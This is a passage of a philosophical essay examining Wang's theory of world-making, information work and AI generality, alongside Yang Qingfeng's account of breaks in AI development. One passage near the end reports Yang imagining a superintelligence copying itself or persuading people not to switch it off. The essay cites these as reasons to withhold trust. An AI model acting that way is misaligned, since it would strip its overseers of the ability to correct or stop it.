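Designers need the distinction between what a constructed world is like and what it should be like more than describers do. They call something a bug when the program does one thing and should do another. Without that distinction, the stone at 9.05 metres could not be a mistake.

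Wang can point out that he describes a unity that preserves distinctions. But in the same passage he denies that anyone can decide where facts end and values begin, and debugging requires people to decide this daily. A stronger argument for his conclusion would draw on philosophers such as Hilary Putnam, who hold that words such as "cruel" describe and evaluate at once. If they are right, facts and values are entangled in ordinary description too, and construction has no special role in joining them.

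### The Bayesian forecast

Wang's preference for starting from the whole led him to predict, in the 2020 article, that the Bayesian school would become increasingly important in AI. He argued that people first grasp a situation through their bodies and senses, and that a machine without these has to do so through Bayesian probability.

Bayes' theorem tells a reasoner how far to trust a model *M* after seeing data *D*:

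P(*M* | *D*) = P(*D* | *M*) × P(*M*) / P(*D*)

Suppose a program observes the island without access to its code and initially assigns equal probability to two models. In the first, each dropped stone rises with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.5. It then observes five dropped stones, all of which rise. The probability of this is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 under the first model and 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 under the second, so the program should now assign the first model a probability of about 95%.

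Bayes' theorem is an odd symbol for world-making, because the program is used to find out how an existing world works, which counts as describing under Wang's own division. Its appeal to Wang is understandable, though, since the reasoner begins with complete models and uses the details to choose between them.

Wang's expectation about which school would lead has so far turned out wrong. The journal received his article on 7 May 2020, and three weeks later OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3. Like GPT-3, the large language models that lead AI in 2026 are neural networks. Their developers train them mainly by gradient descent, adjusting the network's numerical weights in many small steps to reduce its errors. This training normally produces one set of weights rather than probabilities for many rival models. Bayesian methods remain in use, for example to estimate uncertainty or to choose the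 next trial when trials are expensive, and some researchers interpret language models' use of examples in a prompt as approximate Bayesian reasoning. Wang gave no date or measure for his forecast, so a defender could count these as partial successes.

Neural networks are also used to make virtual worlds. *The Sora Moment* (TheSequence, 2026), a newsletter article, calls video-generating models the new physics engines, noting that realistic physics used to require a game engine with explicitly programmed rules for gravity, collision and light. Its main example is Sora, which makes video from a written description. When OpenAI introduced Sora in 2024, it said it was teaching AI to understand and simulate the dynamics of the real world.

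This creates a harder problem for Wang than the failed forecast does. If a model like Sora generated the island, nobody would have set its gravity. The model would have learned regularities from recordings of the primary world, and a user who wanted floating stones would have to ask for them and see what came out. Its developers work up from a mass of particular recordings, as Wang says describers do. The old game engine, with its hand-written laws, fits his account of creative construction better than the AI on which he bases the deeper sense of information civilization.

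## The place of artificial intelligence in information civilization

Wang expects AI to change what people work for, as well as to construct worlds. He denies that its present form can grow into general intelligence, and he thinks the assumptions people give it will shape how everyone lives. His view of work matters most to the larger theory because it explains how an information civilization could come to suit human nature.

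### Work without repetition

In the abstract of his 2024 article on Marx and Engels, Wang also explains how creative work is to replace repetitive toil. As information technology becomes intelligent, AI gradually takes over repetitive labour. He says the natural result is that people move from "digital labour" to "information work" (信息工作), which becomes life's first need.

Marx attached conditions to that hope. In the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* of 1875, he expected labour to become life's prime want only in a higher phase of communist society, once the division of labour no longer enslaved people and common wealth was more abundant. Wang's abstract doesn't include these conditions. But technology alone doesn't determine whether work improves. An insurer that uses software to read claim forms can either give its clerks more interesting work or dismiss them.

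Wang's argument also depends on AI leaving creative work to people, and the evidence from late 2026 is against him. Research mathematics is among the least repetitive kinds of work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

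AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work, which matters because one famous proof might be an exception. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika et al. introduced the index in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026).

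AI still fails on about 59% of these projects, so plenty of creative work remains for people, but they may end up checking the AI's work instead. If a client gives an agent a hundred such projects, someone has to inspect all of them to find the 41 or so good results, which is fairly repetitive. People also still clean most hotel rooms, because a repetitive job can be very hard to automate. AI takes over the tasks its developers can get it to do, and some of those are creative, while some very dull tasks remain for people.

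Work may keep its meaning even when AI can do it. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (Tao et al., September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems but regard solving them as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. If they are right, Claude's proof leaves mathematicians with much of their work still to do, which supports Wang. A student can copy out a correct proof without knowing why it works, and nobody else can understand it for them. Wang's position also fits Marx's phrase, because people who need an activity for its own sake, like the runners who kept running after cars arrived, don't stop needing it when a machine gets better results.

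But the medallists also complained that AI companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark, so a creative practice can suffer even if its purpose survives. Something similar happened in go. In the 2020 article, Wang quotes the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who said in 2017 that AlphaGo had once been close to human and was now getting closer to God. The Korean champion Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo a year before Ke did, retired in 2019, saying that even the world's top player would face an opponent nobody could defeat. Millions of people still play go. Wang can therefore keep the view that people need creative activity, but he can't call its return a natural result of AI. For professionals, it also depends on whether anyone will keep paying them.

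### Generality and general intelligence

Wang might hope that AI's limits will protect human creativity. In the abstract of his 2025 paper *数字智能的通用迷思* ("The General Myth of Digital Intelligence"), he calls current AI built on statistical models and large amounts of data "digital intelligence" (数字智能), with ChatGPT and Sora as its landmarks. He distinguishes its generality (通用性), the breadth of tasks it can handle, from becoming general (通用化), a change in kind into general intelligence. He says the two concepts are incommensurable, so even an endless accumulation of generality would not make AI general.

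The English abstract obscures this distinction by translating both 通用化 and 泛化 (the machine-learning term for handling examples outside the training data) as "generalization". English readers therefore read that digital intelligence has an extraordinary capacity for generalization but can never achieve it.

Wang grants that, within the range of their data, these systems can process language and video better than individual people. He thinks they are important because they extend generality further, from natural language to language in a wider sense, and from human contexts to situations in the world. The last step presumably refers to the move from chatbots to models that generate video.

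The term "incommensurable" comes from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because √2 is not a ratio of whole numbers, so no row of sides is exactly as long as a row of diagonals. The rows can come very close, though. Since 99² = 9801 and 2 × 70² = 9800, 99 sides are only about 0.005 of a side longer than 70 diagonals. Wang more likely means the sense that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn made famous in 1962. Kuhn held that scientists in rival paradigms lack a common measure because they define their terms and problems differently. But this kind of incommensurability holds between ways of describing things, so we can't infer from it what a machine can become.

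A change in one thing can also produce another, even when the two are conceptually different. Temperature is a quantity and steam is a state, yet enough heat turns water into steam. Engels used this example to illustrate the law that quantity turns into quality, which makes it awkward for Wang, who draws on Marx and Engels. Wang could reply, as the philosopher and early AI critic Hubert Dreyfus often did, that someone who climbs taller and taller trees makes steady progress but does not get to the moon. Whether AI's growth is more like heating water or climbing trees depends on how these systems work, not on what "general" means.

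The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard for Wang to hold both his view on labour and his view on generality. If the proof required general intelligence, digital intelligence is already general. If it didn't, AI can do creative work of the highest order without being general, and such work is not reserved for people by AI's supposed limits. Wang could credit Alpöge with the creative part, but Alpöge's own account makes this difficult for the final stretch of the proof.

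### The missing paradigm

Wang says in the 2025 abstract that becoming general would involve a fundamental shift between two paradigms, but he doesn't name them. He calls digital intelligence a form of AI at the level of information encoding. In the abstract of his 2024 paper *人工智能算法的信息存在论意蕴* ("The Ontological Implications of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms"), he describes a shift from a paradigm of entities to one of relations, in which information is a receptive relation. These remarks suggest that a general intelligence would have to take in the world for itself, whereas current AI processes encodings.

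This interpretation of Wang is a guess. In the 2024 abstract, he proposes the relational paradigm for the study of algorithms and does not connect it with general intelligence. The interpretation would also set a low bar, since Wang and Wang count plants as receptive, and a robot vacuum cleaner that turns away from a wall responds to its surroundings at least as well as a plant does.

The 2020 article contains another possible clue, because Wang writes there that intelligence has to evolve within a group of intelligent beings, so algorithms that evolve by themselves would have a social nature. At that time he still thought that current machine learning opened up the prospect of such evolution. One of his examples was AlphaZero, which decisively beat AlphaGo without relying on human knowledge of the game. If a society of machines is what AI lacks, though, developers can run many copies of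 a model together without a new paradigm.

Because Wang does not name the paradigm, it is hard to say what observation could count against him. However many tasks a new system masters, he can call the result more generality, and he holds that even endless generality would not be enough. *论通用人工智能之"通"* (Yan Hongxiu, 2024) offers a more testable standard, on which a system must have certain abilities to be general, including common sense and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. If Wang accepted a list of such abilities as sufficient, a system that had them all without any change of paradigm would refute him. But Yan calls them only necessary, so Wang could still ask for more.

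His opponents also lack a clear standard. Duan Weiwen (2024), in *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建*, argues that generative AI has opened the road to general AI, partly because language models can reflect the structure of the world and give insight into human behaviour. HKU's glossary entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧* quotes a February 2026 news report about philosophers and scientists who argued in *Nature* that general AI already exists. But Liu Yongmou (2024), in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, finds that technical writers have no agreed definition or measure of general AI, so Wang and Duan could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AI is becoming general.

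Wang's claim that digital intelligence achieves its results within the range of the given data is easier to test. Nobody's data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Wang could reply that the data contained the definitions and techniques from which Claude built one, but human mathematicians also build on what they have read. A controlled experiment would be more informative. Developers could remove everything about chess from a model's training data, then give the trained model the rules and time to practise. If it became a strong player and what it learned helped it with another unfamiliar game, its abilities would reach beyond the data its developers gave it. Wang could count the practice games as data too, but then his limit would apply equally to a child learning chess.

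### Yang Qingfeng's breaks

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, also thinks that AI develops through breaks, but puts them in different places. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) rejects the idea that narrow AI grows smoothly into general intelligence and then into superintelligence. Yang compares AI's development to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. The technological break comes when AI turns from a tool into an agent, and the philosophical one when superintelligent systems become knowing subjects. Yang also describes an ontological break, a change in existence itself.

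Yang's main technical example is RT-2, a robot-control model that Google DeepMind trained on robot movements and on images and text from the internet. It could follow commands that were absent from the robot data, such as placing an object on a particular number, and could choose an object to use as a makeshift hammer. Yang sees a degree of subjecthood in this. Wang would probably call it generality, which seems the safer description. Picking a suitable hammer shows that the model can transfer what it has learned to a new task, but a system could do this without purposes of its own.

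Even so, RT-2 gained its new abilities by learning from more kinds of data, and Yang compares AI's uneven progress to bubbles bursting in boiling water. On this view, accumulation can produce a break, which Wang denies. If developers enlarged a system of the present kind and it suddenly acquired the abilities on Yan's list, that would support Yang's view over Wang's.

Yang discusses a different thesis of Wang's, the "upgrade of existence". According to Yang, Wang took this concept from the philosopher Zhao Tingyang and made it central to his account of what AI means for existence. Yang thinks "upgrade" suits a technology that opens up new ways of living but implies too much continuity for superintelligence, and prefers a "leap of being", after Kierkegaard's leap of faith. On this reading, Wang emphasizes continuity only months after he published an argument for a gap that no amount of progress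 can close. The two views are compatible because the upgrade concerns human existence and the gap concerns machines.

Yang suggests that people trust AI conditionally while it is a tool, but may have no choice except to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. Yet Yang also imagines such a system copying itself or talking people out of switching it off, which are good reasons to withhold trust. In the 2026 article *超级智能与存在论难题的破解*, Yang adds that the meaning of superintelligence points to questions beyond experience, which makes it even harder to test than Wang's missing paradigm.

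### Who sets the premises

Wang's ethics requires people to examine the assumptions behind a system, which they cannot do while trusting it unconditionally. In the 2020 article, he places "world-making algorithms" above those for data mining and deep learning. He says the key problem with world-making algorithms is their premises, which people set before construction starts. These range from the settings of an information system to choices about the direction of human evolution. He considers ethics the part of world-making philosophy that most urgently needs work and, citing his 2019 article on the subject, adds that its problems must be treated as a whole.

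Wang explains what a premise is by quoting Robin Hill's remark that mathematicians' successful use of numbers is a given on which philosophers can build. The example shows how easily a foundation goes unnoticed. It also makes premises seem more harmless than they often are, because everybody who counts uses the same numbers and can check the sums. Readers of a news feed, however, have not agreed on how it ranks stories and often do not know how it does so.

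The most specific risk Wang names comes from such feeds. He quotes a 2019 article by Lü Shan, who says that algorithms lack the professional ethics of a gatekeeper. Lü adds that if algorithms are to create a world for us by deciding what we see, they must show us challenging and important things as well as relevant ones. The passage closely follows a 2011 talk by the American activist Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble", but Pariser said that algorithms "curate" the world, while the Chinese text says "create" (创造). The risk is real under either verb, but the difference matters to Wang's theory. An editor who keeps a war off the front page has not created a world without war, so the risk is an example of world-making only if algorithms do more than curate.

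Wang also quotes Jérôme Béranger, a writer on digital ethics, who sees algorithms as a digital form of the old God, present everywhere and guiding people's choices. Wang sensibly replies that people make this world through algorithms, so it is not entirely the work of a digital God. This keeps the responsibility with people, but "people" includes both the few who decide how a feed ranks the news and the many who read it. Wang does not say which of them should choose the premises or how readers could challenge the choice, and if a trained model generates the world, perhaps nobody chose them.

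Wang considers making "people" the highest level of world-making. This includes humans changing their own bodies, AI evolving, and human and artificial agents coexisting and merging. He presents all this as a distant prospect for philosophy, and the article contains no scenario in which AI escapes control or destroys humanity. He comes closest to a warning when he insists that the premises are vital, because some of them determine the direction of human evolution.

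Coexisting with AI and merging with it raise different problems, although Wang lists them together. People who live alongside AI agents need rules, such as who may switch an agent off or who owns what it makes, and they can revise those rules when they work badly. Merging is harder to correct. The designers of a virtual island can visit it and change the gravity if they dislike it, but people who had merged with AI would judge the result with minds that the merger had altered. They might approve of it only because the merger had changed what they approve of.
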